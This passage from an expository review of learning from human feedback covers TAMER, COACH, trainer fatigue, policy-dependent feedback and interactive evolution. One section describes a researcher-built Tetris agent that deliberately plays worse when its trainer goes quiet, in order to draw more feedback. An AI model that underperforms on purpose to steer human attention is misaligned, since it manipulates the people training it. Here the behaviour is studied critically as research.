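$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(h - \hat{H}(s,a)\big)\,\phi(s,a)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If the agent predicted 0.2 and the trainer gave 1, the error is 0.8, and the prediction rises for this placement and for others like it. Punishment lowers the prediction until another placement has a higher one, and the agent then tries something new.

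An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up the rewards it predicts far into the future. A TAMER agent uses only the reward it predicts for its next action, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered the long-term consequences.

When the trainer gives no reward, the agent changes nothing. Knox and Stone designed it this way because the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have quit because the agent is good enough. This avoids one of the problems seen with Cobot's users, since a lack of reward can't lower the agent's estimate of a good action. But once the trainer stops giving reward, the agent's policy stays fixed and it stops improving.

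In Tetris the agent places less than one piece per second, so the trainer can respond to each placement. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to respond to each action. Knox and Stone therefore assumed that a trainer pressing a key was responding to something 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that interval equally likely. If the press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. A trainer who takes longer than 0.6 seconds to respond will reward the wrong actions.

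Nine people trained Tetris agents in the first experiment. After two practice runs, their agents were clearing about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best automated methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but learned nothing in their first hundred games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because, they said, they didn't think they could train the agent to play any better. They may have been right, since later TAMER agents that used a more detailed description of the board cleared hundreds of lines per game. Seeing no point in continuing is different from being tired or fully satisfied with the agent's play.

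### Teachers and critics

Knox and Stone's trainers knew they were teaching an agent. If people stop giving feedback once an agent seems good enough, people who don't think they are teaching might keep giving it. Knox, Glass and colleagues tested this in *How humans teach agents* (2012) with 57 undergraduates who watched an agent play Tetris. They told 27 of them that the agent was learning from their feedback. They told the other 30 that they were critiquing a recording of an agent learning, although it was learning from their feedback too. Everyone watched the agent place at least 720 pieces.

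The two groups gave feedback equally often, and their agents played equally well. The researchers calculated that the data favoured "no difference" over a difference by more than four to one on both measures. Some of the researchers had expected the teachers to give much less feedback once the agent was playing reasonably well, but this did not happen.

The instructions may have hidden such an effect, however. They told participants to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, which in effect asked them to judge every move, and both groups responded at a high rate. In the next experiment, Knox and colleagues asked participants to press a key only if they felt it necessary to reward or punish the agent. Trainers with the same kind of agent gave feedback less often than the teachers had in the first experiment. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments,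 but the drop suggests that changing the wording of the instructions can affect how much feedback trainers give more than changing what they believe about their role.

### An agent that played worse when its trainer went quiet

The next experiment tested whether an agent could get more feedback by misbehaving. Seventy-nine undergraduates trained Tetris agents. In the "greedy" group of 19, the agent always made the move it predicted the trainer would like best. In the "reactive" group of 30, the agent chose at random among its best, second-best, upper-quartile, median and worst moves, and the less feedback it had received recently, the more likely it was to choose a bad one.

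The measure of recent feedback was

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{a}{b}, \qquad a \leftarrow 0.2a + f, \qquad b \leftarrow 0.2b + 1$$

where $f$ is 1 if the trainer responded to the latest move and 0 otherwise. For a trainer who has responded to every move, the frequency is 1. Missing a single move lowers it to 0.2, and missing two lowers it to 0.04, so the agent's play could deteriorate almost at once.

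Bad play might draw more feedback because there is more to criticise. To control for this, the researchers added a third group of 30 trainers, whose agents misbehaved according to the feedback record of a matched trainer in the reactive group. These trainers saw a similar amount of bad play, but it did not depend on their own feedback.

Across the full sample, the researchers found no significant difference in how often the three groups gave feedback. When they tested the agents afterwards with the misbehaviour turned off, the greedy group's agents had learned to play significantly better than those in either of the other groups, which was the opposite of the effect they wanted.

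The researchers then looked only at trainers whose agents regularly cleared more than ten lines, since a bad move stands out only if the agent usually makes good ones. In this subset the reactive group gave feedback most often, but its lead over the greedy group was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The groups are also hard to compare, because the subset contains 16 of the 19 greedy trainers but only 10 of the 30 in each of the other groups. This is partly because the researchers dropped both members of a matched pair if either one failed. People who successfully trained an agent that sometimes deliberately made its worst move may have been unusually diligent from the start.

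The full sample doesn't support Knox and colleagues' conclusion that they had established a causal link between misbehaviour and a teacher's attention, or the claim, repeated in later TAMER papers, that misbehaving agents got more feedback.

If the effect is real, it counts against fatigue in the strict sense, because trainers don't get a rest while the agent plays badly. Someone who stops giving feedback while the agent plays well and resumes when it makes mistakes still has effort to spare. But the experiment compared average rates and did not track whether individual trainers who had stopped started again. Trainers might also resume because they had been satisfied until the agent failed, or because their feedback was policy-dependent, a possibility that later experiments with a virtual dog tested directly. Mild fatigue remains possible too, since people who are only slightly tired can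 usually make an effort when something goes wrong.

Extra feedback might not have helped the agent anyway. Knox and colleagues suspect that examples from bad moves were less useful because they taught the agent to tell mediocre placements from terrible ones, when it needed to tell the best from the second best. Frustrated trainers may also have judged less carefully. To separate these explanations, the researchers proposed relabeling the same moves with a fixed scoring rule and retraining the agents, but they did not report doing so.

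### Showing the trainer a graph

A gentler way to keep trainers engaged is to show them how the agent is doing. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues let people train a Tetris agent from home as often as they liked for a week. They recruited 70 people and analysed the 51 who completed at least some training under the right ID. Sixteen saw a bar graph above the board showing how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, 19 saw one showing how uncertain the agent was about each move, and 16 saw no graph.

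The uncertainty score was really a measure of coverage. The program found the three earlier board positions most similar to the current one among those that had received feedback, and combined their distances $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$:

$$U = 0.55\,d_1 + 0.30\,d_2 + 0.15\,d_3$$

Any key press could therefore bring the bars down, whether or not the judgement behind it was right.

| Compared with no graph | Performance graph | Uncertainty graph |
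|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 220% more | 128% more |
| Pieces placed during training | 565% more | 274% more |
| Key presses | 165% more | 390% more |
| Lines cleared per game after training (no graph: 926.5) | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

Both graphs kept people training for longer and increased the total amount of feedback. People who saw the performance graph watched over six times as many pieces fall as the group without a graph, but gave less than three times as much feedback. Their rate of feedback per piece was therefore about 60% lower, and they seem to have spent much of the extra time just watching. With the uncertainty graph, the rate per piece was about 30% higher than without a graph, and feedback declined much more slowly.

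The agents that received the most feedback played worst, but the differences in play were not statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that nearly five times as much feedback brought no measurable benefit. Li, Whiteson and colleagues reanalysed the same experiment in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015) and found that the agents made essentially all their progress in about the first 600 moves. Every trainer without a graph had stopped by move 2,800, while some people in the other groups went on for far longer. Stopping early probably made little difference to how well the agents played.

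Li and colleagues suspected that people who saw the uncertainty graph were pressing keys just to shrink the bars. To test whether this could explain the results, they took the records of trainers who had seen no graph and added random rewards and punishments to some of the moves those trainers had left unmarked. When they did this to 25% of the unmarked moves, the resulting agents played about as badly as those trained with the uncertainty graph and had about the same average uncertainty. For the later part of training, adding random feedback to 50% of the unmarked moves matched the uncertainty scores better, which suggests that people became more distracted once the agent had stopped improving. The simulation shows only that careless feedback could have produced the pattern.

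Among people who saw the uncertainty graph, those who scored higher on empathy in a questionnaire tended to train worse agents (r = −0.73). They may have been trying to help an agent that looked unsure. But only 38 people across all three groups completed the questionnaire, and this was one of many correlations the researchers tested.

Li and colleagues summarise the experiment with a management saying, "you get what you measure". A graph that brings trainers' attention back directs it to whatever the graph measures, which in this experiment was only loosely connected to good play.

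### Competing with friends

Next, the researchers tested competition between trainers. In *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents* (2014), Li, Hung and colleagues had 85 people train Tetris agents through a Facebook app. One group saw the basic game, and another saw the performance graph. A third also saw a leaderboard that ranked their agent against those of their Facebook friends and all other users of the app. The fourth had the leaderboard and got Facebook notifications about their ranking when they were away from the app.

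People with a leaderboard trained for longer and gave feedback on more moves, and their agents played better at the end. Adding notifications raised the average training time further but lowered the median, so the higher average probably came from a few very persistent trainers. Agents played no better when their trainers had notifications as well as the leaderboard. The researchers later suggested that some of these trainers had moved on to more complex behaviour, which suited a different idea of good play from the one used to score the agents.

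Trainers who moved the mouse over the leaderboard more often also trained for longer and produced better agents. With notifications, the correlation between mouse-overs and training time was 0.89. This doesn't show that looking at the leaderboard made people train more, since anyone who spends longer in the app has more chances to look at it.

### Infinite Mario in a museum

These experiments were small, and most of the participants were adults. The researchers ran a much larger test at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained agents to play Infinite Mario, a version of Super Mario Bros. *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015) reports that 209 were adults and 352 were children. Families and groups of friends trained in the same room for up to 15 minutes, each person at a separate table with a camera on the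 screen. The researchers analysed data from 498 of the 561 visitors.

The researchers divided the visitors into four groups. Two groups saw a leaderboard of the people in the room and two did not. In one group of each pair, visitors were told that the agent would learn from their facial expressions as well as their key presses, although it used only the key presses.

In all four groups, feedback rose and then fell sharply within 15 minutes, a short time to become exhausted by pressing two keys. It fell even though all the trainers could see a graph of their agent's performance, the kind of display that had kept Tetris trainers giving feedback for longer.

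Some visitors gave less feedback even though they still had more to teach. Agents typically improved quickly and then got worse. The researchers noticed that many trainers began by teaching Mario to run to the right, which was easy and earned 100 points for finishing a level. They then moved on to harder behaviour, such as collecting mushrooms, which earned no points. This meant making Mario stop and turn back, undoing what he had learned. A falling score could therefore mean that a trainer had become more ambitious.

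Competition had a small effect at most. Visitors who saw the leaderboard gave somewhat more feedback than those who did not (p = 0.05), but the difference was weaker among visitors told to use facial expressions (p = 0.15). Direct comparisons of the agents' final scores showed no significant benefit from competition. A later analysis in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016) did find one (p = 0.035), mainly among the best trainers. It also found that asking for facial expressions led to worse agents when the trainers were girls under 13.

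### Reading faces instead of keys

The researchers had filmed the visitors because they hoped to use facial expressions as feedback when people stopped giving it by hand. People often smile or frown without meaning to teach anything, so their expressions might give the agent more to learn from without any extra effort from the trainer.

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* cut a two-second clip around each of about 207,000 key presses and trained a neural network to tell from the face alone whether the press was a reward or a punishment. It tested the network on people the network had not seen before, where a random guess would be right about half the time.

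| Visitors | Key presses classified correctly |
|---|---|
| No leaderboard, not told to use their faces | 66% |
| No leaderboard, told to use their faces | 70% |
| Leaderboard, not told to use their faces | 73% |
| Leaderboard, told to use their faces | 78% |

The researchers then retrained the agents from the recordings, replacing each key press with the network's guess. Agents in the first three groups learned little more than they would have from random feedback. Those in the last group reached a score of about 10, compared with about 20 for agents that received the correct sign every time. Agents trained on the original key presses, which also conveyed the strength of each judgement, recovered better after the mid-session decline.

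This falls well short of the original goal. The network made predictions only at moments when the visitor had pressed a key, so the experiment doesn't show whether facial expressions are useful when the visitor stops pressing keys, which is when they were supposed to replace that feedback. A smile at those times might have nothing to do with Mario. The network was also least accurate with people who hadn't been told to use their faces and weren't competing with anyone, and these people are the most like ordinary users. Asking users to exaggerate their expressions would improve accuracy, but it would also give them another task that they could get tired of.

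### Saying what to do next

All these trainers judged what the agent had already done. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared this evaluative advice with informative advice, in which the person recommends the next action. They explained the best strategy for Mountain Car to 20 university students with no machine-learning experience, then had them advise an agent. Ten students pressed a key to agree or disagree with its last action, and the other ten pressed a key to send the car left or right. Each student had half a second per step to respond and could stop when the agent seemed to have learned the task or when they got tired of advising it.

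Students who recommended actions gave advice on more than twice as many steps as the evaluative group (p = 0.037). They also responded to nearly twice the share of their opportunities, but with so few people this difference could be chance (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues count it as significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146, which is well above the usual 0.05 and equal to the p-value of another of their results. The two groups were about equally content with how much time they had spent.

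The difference in accuracy was much clearer. Recommendations matched the best action almost twice as often as evaluations were correct, and their accuracy varied much less from person to person. Bignold and colleagues think that slow responses explain much of the gap. In Mountain Car, the best action is usually the same from one step to the next, so "left" is probably still good advice if it arrives a step late. But an untrained agent chooses almost at random, so a late "good" may be applied to a different action. TAMER spreads credit over earlier actions to deal with this problem, but the evaluative agent in this experiment did not. The students may therefore have been better judges than the results suggest.

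Two thirds of the evaluations were positive. People also gave advice more often in situations that the car reached only once it was driving well, and these tended to be the last ones they advised on before quitting. Bignold and colleagues suggest that a competent agent is easier to advise. If so, feedback doesn't have to decline as an agent improves, although each student trained for only one episode.

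## A virtual dog: feedback that falls because the learner improves

Some trainers in the TAMER experiments may have given less feedback because they were tired, and others because their agents had improved. Counting key presses can't separate these explanations, since both predict fewer presses. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) noticed this ambiguity in the earlier studies and, in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, looked at whether feedback was positive or negative. A tired trainer might stop praising an action but has no obvious reason to start punishing it.

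### The same step, praised or punished

MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers don't say how many people took part. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task because of earlier training, and showed examples of each. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest safe route.

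After every step, the participant moved a slider whose labels ranged from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The researchers scored the answers from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing. Each dog made three trips from the same starting square. The researchers had programmed every trip in advance, so the feedback did not affect the dog's behaviour. On the first two trips, one group saw a bad dog, one saw an alright dog and one saw a good dog. On the third trip, every dog behaved like an alright dog. The first step of that trip was identical for everyone, and the researchers compared the feedback each group gave it.

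Participants who had watched a bad dog gave this step an average of +9.8 (median 24). Those who had watched an alright dog gave it −18.3 (median −23.5), and those who had watched a good dog gave it −10.8 (median −18). The bad-dog group differed significantly from both other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

Fatigue is a poor explanation for this result. Participants had watched only two short trips, and the slider returned to the middle before each answer. Someone who had stopped making an effort would have left it there, which would have pulled the averages toward zero, not below it. But because participants had to respond to every step, the experiment shows only that people judge an action partly by what came before, not how much less feedback they would give in a long session. Telling people that their dog was "bad" or "good" may also have shaped their expectations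 before it moved.

### Better than usual

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that human feedback resembles the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then behaves as usual. $V(s)$ is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from $s$ onward, which is the average of the $Q$ values weighted by how often the agent chooses each action. An action therefore has a positive advantage only if it is better than the agent's usual behaviour.

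Suppose, with invented numbers, that going around the green squares is worth 10 and crossing them is worth 0. If the dog goes around them with probability $p$ and otherwise crosses them, its usual behaviour is worth $10p$ on average. Going around has an advantage of $10(1-p)$, and crossing has an advantage of $-10p$.

| Chance of going around | Value of usual behaviour | Feedback for going around | Feedback for crossing | Average strength of feedback |
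|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | +8 | −2 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 5 | +5 | −5 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 9 | +1 | −9 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 9.9 | +0.1 | −9.9 | 0.2 |

Praise for the right choice shrinks from 8 to 0.1, even though this trainer never tires. The last column averages the size of the feedback, whether praise or punishment, and it rises at first, then falls almost to zero. If punishment counts as negative, the average is zero in every row. For example, when the dog chooses correctly 90% of the time, the average is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 9 = 0$. The average reward therefore wouldn't show whether the dog was learning.

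A detour worth 6 would have an advantage of about +6 for a dog that nearly always crosses the green squares, but about −4 for one that nearly always takes the best route. The trainer would therefore praise the detour early on and punish it later, as in the experiment.

The formula doesn't fit the results perfectly. If a dog always takes the detour, another detour has an advantage of zero, yet participants clearly punished the dog that had been alright all along. The formula also predicts that they would be harshest with the dog that had been good, and they were not. They may have been comparing the dog with the ideal route as well as with its own past, or losing patience with a dog that had ignored them for two trips. The experiment gives good evidence against a fixed scale, but weaker evidence for the advantage function.

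Animal trainers learn to praise a behaviour less as the animal adopts it. In an earlier version of the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this reduces the trainer's work and removes the need to separate training from ordinary use. By that standard, Users M and S were teaching sensibly when they gave Cobot less feedback.

### Why weak praise can undo a good habit

A TAMER agent always chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, so weaker praise can make it stop choosing a correct action. Suppose staying still is correct, and the agent predicts a reward of 4 for staying still and 3 for moving forward. It stays still, and the trainer gives a mild reward of 1. If the agent corrects half of its prediction error, its prediction for staying still falls to $4 + 0.5(1-4) = 2.5$. Moving forward now has the higher prediction, so the agent stops doing what the trainer has just praised.

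MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still when it saw a pink ball and move forward when it saw only a cylinder. Using TAMER, they gave it many rapid rewards to teach it to stay, then taught it to move toward the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after a single reward it drove forward.

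Their own algorithm, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), avoids this problem. In an actor-critic method, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates whether each one turned out better or worse than expected. COACH uses the trainer's feedback in place of the critic's estimate. If $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy $\pi$, then feedback $f$ changes them by

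$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The fraction gives the direction that makes the latest action more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Even weak positive feedback makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely. Zero feedback changes nothing, so a satisfied trainer can stop giving feedback without erasing what the agent has learned.

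The TurtleBot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER it learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget old lessons while learning new ones. But the trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately praised the robot less as it improved, which suits COACH.

The researchers also compared the algorithms in a simulated grid, using formulas to generate the feedback. When the formula was the advantage function, COACH learned best, and 29% of the TAMER runs failed to improve in 100 episodes. When each action always earned the same feedback, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. Which algorithm works better therefore depends on how the trainer gives feedback.

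COACH can also settle on a poor policy because it ignores the discount factor, which determines how much less a distant reward counts than an immediate one. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) corrected this in a variant called E-COACH, described in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. They proved that it converges whether the trainer gives fixed rewards, marks actions right or wrong, or follows the advantage function. The proofs assume that the trainer applies one of these methods consistently, which a tired or distracted person might not do.

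### What silence means

TAMER and COACH both leave the policy alone when the trainer gives no feedback. But silence can carry information, and what it means depends on the trainer. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Something from Nothing*, modelled this with three numbers. The trainer misjudges whether an action was right with probability $\epsilon$. The trainer then stays silent with probability $\mu^+$ after an action that seems right and $\mu^-$ after one that seems wrong. This gives

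$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{right}) = (1-\epsilon)\mu^+ + \epsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{wrong}) = \epsilon\mu^+ + (1-\epsilon)\mu^-$$

A trainer who usually praises right actions but seldom punishes wrong ones might have $\mu^+ = 0.1$, $\mu^- = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$. Silence then follows 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones, so it is strong evidence of a mistake. If the trainer mainly punishes, the two values of $\mu$ swap and silence is equally strong evidence of success. If the trainer responds to nearly everything, silence is very little evidence either way.

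Loftin and colleagues estimated these numbers for people who trained a virtual dog to chase rats off the screen. In their first two studies, 105 people took part, many of them from online dog-training groups. The researchers classified 227 training sessions:

- In 125, the trainer usually praised right actions and seldom punished wrong ones.
- In 93, the trainer usually responded to both.
- In 6, the trainer usually punished wrong actions and seldom praised right ones.
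- In 3, the trainer seldom responded to either.

The trainers in the third study came from Mechanical Turk, and in 446 of 519 sessions they usually responded to both right and wrong actions. Trainers in all three studies very rarely used silence to signal approval.

This fits poorly with the idea that praise fades as the learner improves, because trainers who had stopped praising good behaviour would have moved into the last two groups. In the first study, only 4 of the 135 sessions that began with frequent praise ended with the trainer praising half of the right actions or fewer. But participants ended each session themselves when they thought the dog had learned, so satisfied trainers could have left before their praise faded. Another change does fit the advantage function, under which mistakes by a competent dog should draw stronger punishment, as in the worked example. Of 64 sessions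 that began with praise and little punishment, 10 ended with frequent punishment as well, often after the dog had improved.

A learner can interpret a trainer's silence if it takes the trainer's habits into account. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* introduced two algorithms that do this. One needs a description of the trainer's habits in advance, and the other estimates them from the feedback. Both learned faster than algorithms that treat feedback as a number. Changes in habit are harder to handle. If a trainer who used to praise every success gets tired and stops, a learner using the old estimate will treat the silence as disapproval.

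### Harsher ratings after a better performance

People may mark an agent down for improving even when they have no teaching strategy. Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, tested this in six experiments with 900 online participants, who watched videos of agents playing Atari games and rated them from 1 to 5. Participants rated a middling player higher than a control group did if they had just watched a weak one, and lower if they had just watched an expert. This pattern, which psychologists call a contrast effect, appeared in Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout.

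A contrast effect could also explain the result with the virtual dog. An experimenter could distinguish it from a teaching strategy by briefly showing trainers someone else's more skilled dog. Contrast would make them harsher with their own dog, but a strategy based on their own dog's progress would not.

Ramesh and colleagues then simulated trainers who became harder to please. They multiplied the game's real reward by a number that started at 1 and fell as the agent's best score rose, either in a straight line or exponentially. In some runs the simulated trainer adjusted this number only once, halfway through training. In others the trainer adjusted it after every new high score. These are the average scores at the end of training:

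| Game | Full reward | Adjusted once, linear | Adjusted once, exponential | Adjusted at every high score, linear | Adjusted at every high score, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.4 | 16.0 | 4.1 | −20.3 | −6.8 |
| Breakout | 24.2 | 40.9 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Space Invaders | 83.1 | 99.8 | 57.2 | 3.4 | 43.8 |
| Beam Rider | 489.4 | 988.5 | 121.9 | 527.5 | 239.7 |

The researchers conclude that agents learn worse when the trainer's standards change more often or more steeply. Steep changes lowered scores in every game, by about 98% in Breakout. The effect of frequency is less consistent. In Beam Rider, the agent with frequent linear changes outscored the one with full reward, and frequent exponential changes did less damage than a single exponential change. Scores were higher with a single linear change in all four games.

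The damage probably has a similar cause to the TurtleBot's mistake. An agent that has learned to expect a large reward receives a smaller one for an equally good move, and treats the move as worse than expected. The researchers chose the curves themselves, so the simulation doesn't show that real trainers reduce their feedback this steeply.

### When the trainer leaves

Feedback can also stop altogether. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) simulated a trainer who responds at each step with a fixed probability and leaves for good after a set time. The agents had to cross a small maze in one task, and pick up a taxi passenger and drop them at the right place in another. The trainer gave +1 for a step that reduced the distance to the target and −1 otherwise, sometimes a step or two late.

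The researchers compared several learners, including Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER that uses a neural network. All of them learned more slowly when feedback was less frequent, and Deep TAMER suffered most. When the trainer left after 30 episodes, it stopped improving. DQN-TAMER kept improving because it also learned from the task's own reward, such as a point for reaching the goal. It chose the action with the highest value of

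$$\alpha_q\,\hat{Q}(s,a) + \alpha_h\,\hat{H}(s,a)$$

where $\hat{Q}$ predicts long-term reward from the task and $\hat{H}$ predicts the trainer's feedback. Both weights start at 1, but $\alpha_h$ shrinks by 0.01% at every step, to about 0.37 after 10,000 steps and less than 0.01 after 50,000. The trainer therefore guides early exploration and has almost no influence later on.

This protects the learner from a trainer who quits for any reason, but only if the task supplies a reward of its own. Such a reward is hard to write for a chat-room agent meant to entertain. The simulated trainer also leaves on schedule, however well the agent is doing, so the experiment can't help explain why real people stop.

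An alternative is to train a model to imitate the trainer's feedback. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 adults guided agents through three games, two of which involved searching a maze for a treasure or an opponent. Participants rated the agent continuously for ten minutes by moving a mouse over a scale. During that time, a neural network learned to predict their ratings, and it then supplied the ratings for another ten minutes. In the maze games, the agents' success rates were up to 30% higher than those of agents that learned without people.

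Continuous rating removes silence from the data, but participants may still stop paying attention. A participant whose mind wanders may leave the mouse where it is, and the agent will keep receiving that rating. The copy also relies on Zhang and colleagues' assumption that feedback is a fixed function of the situation and the action, which the virtual dog experiment contradicts. If people judge an agent against its recent behaviour, a copy of their ratings mixes their standards from the first minute with those from the tenth.

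Ji and Chen (2025), two of the same researchers, later found signs of this in the GUIDE data. In *Pref-GUIDE*, they compared moments that looked nearly identical but were at least 100 time steps apart, and found that the same person had often rated them very differently. They think participants had raised their standards. Lapses of attention could also explain these differences, and the comparison doesn't show whether ratings of similar behaviour fell steadily.

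The remedy works whatever causes a trainer's standard to shift. It compares only ratings given within the same five seconds and keeps only their order. Suppose two actions deserve 7 and 5, and the trainer subtracts a personal standard from each. With a standard of 4 the ratings are +3 and +1, and with a standard of 8 they are −1 and −3. The first action is rated 2 points higher both times. Each five-second window holds ten ratings, which yield 45 comparisons. The method counts very small differences as ties.

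In the maze games, the agents trained for 50 more minutes on a reward model built from these comparisons. Agents trained with feedback from the 15 participants who scored highest on cognitive tests outperformed GUIDE in all three games, but those trained with feedback from all 50 did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Combining the 50 participants' models by vote on each comparison gave the best results overall and beat a reward designed by experts in both maze games. That gain requires 50 trainers, so it doesn't help someone teaching a robot alone.

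*CueLearner* (2025) also uses a model of a person's feedback to refine an agent without asking the person again. The model's predictions become less reliable with each refinement, because the agent moves further from the behaviour that the person judged. One proposed remedy is to collect new feedback on the refined behaviour, which requires the person to return.

Letting the learner judge itself can go wrong faster. In the simulated shopping experiments, Kongsilp found that models learning from their own judgements at first improved as quickly as models learning from the true outcomes, then lost most of the gain. After 14 days they averaged 27.0, compared with 63.2 for models learning from true outcomes and 14.2 for models that did not learn. Models that relied on the shoppers' stated verdicts averaged 41.6, although none had more than seven lessons. Three of those five runs reached 54 to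 61, while the other two barely improved. A few real judgements can evidently improve a model substantially, but with so few, much depends on luck.

### A new mistake

The worked example suggests how to tell fatigue from policy dependence. When the dog goes around the green squares 99% of the time, the trainer has almost nothing to respond to. If the dog then crosses them, a trainer whose feedback depends on the dog's policy would punish it at nearly full strength, while a fatigued trainer would stay quiet or respond only weakly.

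An experimenter could wait until a trainer's feedback had dropped, then have the agent make an unexpected mistake. A second group, whose agent kept behaving well, would show how feedback changes without the mistake. Knox and colleagues came close to this with their misbehaving Tetris agents, but feedback seemed to increase again only among a selected subset of trainers.

If feedback returned, that would not prove policy dependence, because a satisfied or habituated trainer with a fixed scale might also respond. To distinguish the two, the experimenter could have the agent repeat a mediocre action that the trainer had praised early on. A policy-dependent trainer should now punish the action, while a trainer with a fixed scale should still approve of it or say nothing.

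Detecting mild fatigue would take a different design. Two groups would watch the same 500 actions, but one would rate all of them and the other only the last 50. Both groups would then have seen the same behaviour from the agent before it made the mistake. They should respond to the mistake equally strongly if feedback depends only on the agent's policy, but the people who had rated all 500 actions should respond more weakly or more slowly if they are fatigued.

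## What each answer costs the user: time, fatigue and trust

People who trained a virtual dog or a Tetris agent could stop giving feedback while the agent carried on. But in interactive evolution, the program can't continue until somebody has judged its latest results, so researchers in that field ran into user fatigue early. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveyed about 250 papers and named human fatigue as the biggest remaining problem.

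### Breeding a picture

Evolutionary computation searches for a good design by imitating natural selection. The program creates a population of designs, gives each one a fitness score, and produces the next generation by combining and randomly altering the best ones. If a formula can calculate fitness, a computer can repeat this cycle thousands of times. Nobody has a formula for whether a picture is attractive or a hearing aid sounds natural, so in interactive evolution a person scores the designs.

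Richard Dawkins started the field in 1986 with "biomorphs", insect-like figures that he bred on a screen by choosing which ones would have offspring. Researchers later used the method for jazz solos, hearing aids, coffee blends and pictures of criminal suspects.

SBART, a program that evolves abstract pictures, shows 20 at a time. The user selects the ones they like, and the program breeds 20 more. Takagi puts the usual limit for interactive evolution at 10 or 20 generations, which for SBART would mean looking at 200 to 400 pictures. Researchers who evolved Lego robots whose movements appealed to children needed only five to seven generations of nine robots, or 45 to 63 judgements.

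A simple genetic algorithm may need hundreds or thousands of evaluations to find good solutions, according to the patent *Methods and systems for interactive computing*, and most people tire long before they reach the best result.

Sounds and films take more effort than pictures because the user usually has to play them one at a time and remember the earlier ones. A generation of 20 five-second clips takes 100 seconds to play, so 20 generations would take 33 minutes even if the user never replayed anything.

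Takagi's limit is a rule of thumb, not based on measurements of how people's judgements change over a session. He notes that many tasks need few generations because users want roughly the right kind of design rather than the single best one. So some people who stop after 15 generations probably do so because they are satisfied, not because they are tired.

### What makes judging tiring

How tiring feedback is depends on the rating scale as well as the number of judgements. People can't reliably tell 62 points from 63 on a 100-point scale, and Takagi argues that trying tires them. In user tests, a coarser scale, with perhaps five or seven levels, significantly reduced fatigue. It also gives the program less information, but in simulations this mattered only after tens or hundreds of generations, when most users would already have stopped.

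In experiments on speech filters, listeners who always heard the same recording found the filters easy to compare, but they became bored and tired. The best arrangement used one recording for every filter in a generation and a different one for the next generation. Listeners still had to judge every filter, so some of the earlier strain probably came from hearing the same recording repeatedly, which fits habituation or boredom better than fatigue in the strict sense.

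Another experiment compared two interfaces for rating sounds. In one, listeners chose which of 20 sounds to play, while in the other, the next sound started as soon as they had rated the last. The automatic version worked better. Unlike the teachers who resented Simon's constant questions, these listeners lost control only over the order of the sounds, and they saved a click on each one.

Extra work on each judgement can also shorten the whole job. In a system for reconstructing a suspect's face, users could lock a feature that looked right so that later generations would not change it. Each step took 30% longer, but users finished sooner overall and produced a face closer to the target.

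A faster search doesn't always feel less tiring. One method found good designs in fewer generations, but user tests showed no significant drop in fatigue. The method was tested on only one task, drawing faces.

### A model that stands in for the user

A program can also learn to predict the user's scores, so the user has to give fewer of them. One system that Takagi describes generates 200 designs and predicts each one's score from its similarity to designs the user has already rated. It then shows the user only the 10 with the highest predicted scores.

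Llorà, Sastry and colleagues (2005), in *Combating user fatigue in iGAs* (interactive genetic algorithms), proposed a substitute that learns from the user's choices instead of scores. The choices rank some designs above others but leave many pairs uncompared, and the program extends this partial order to a complete one. It then uses support vector machines, a standard machine-learning method, to fit a formula to the ranking. This formula, the synthetic fitness, can score designs the user has never seen.

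Suppose a user prefers A to B, A to C, B to D and C to D. One simple way to rank the designs is to give each a score of

$$s(x) = \text{designs that } x \text{ beats} - \text{designs that beat } x$$

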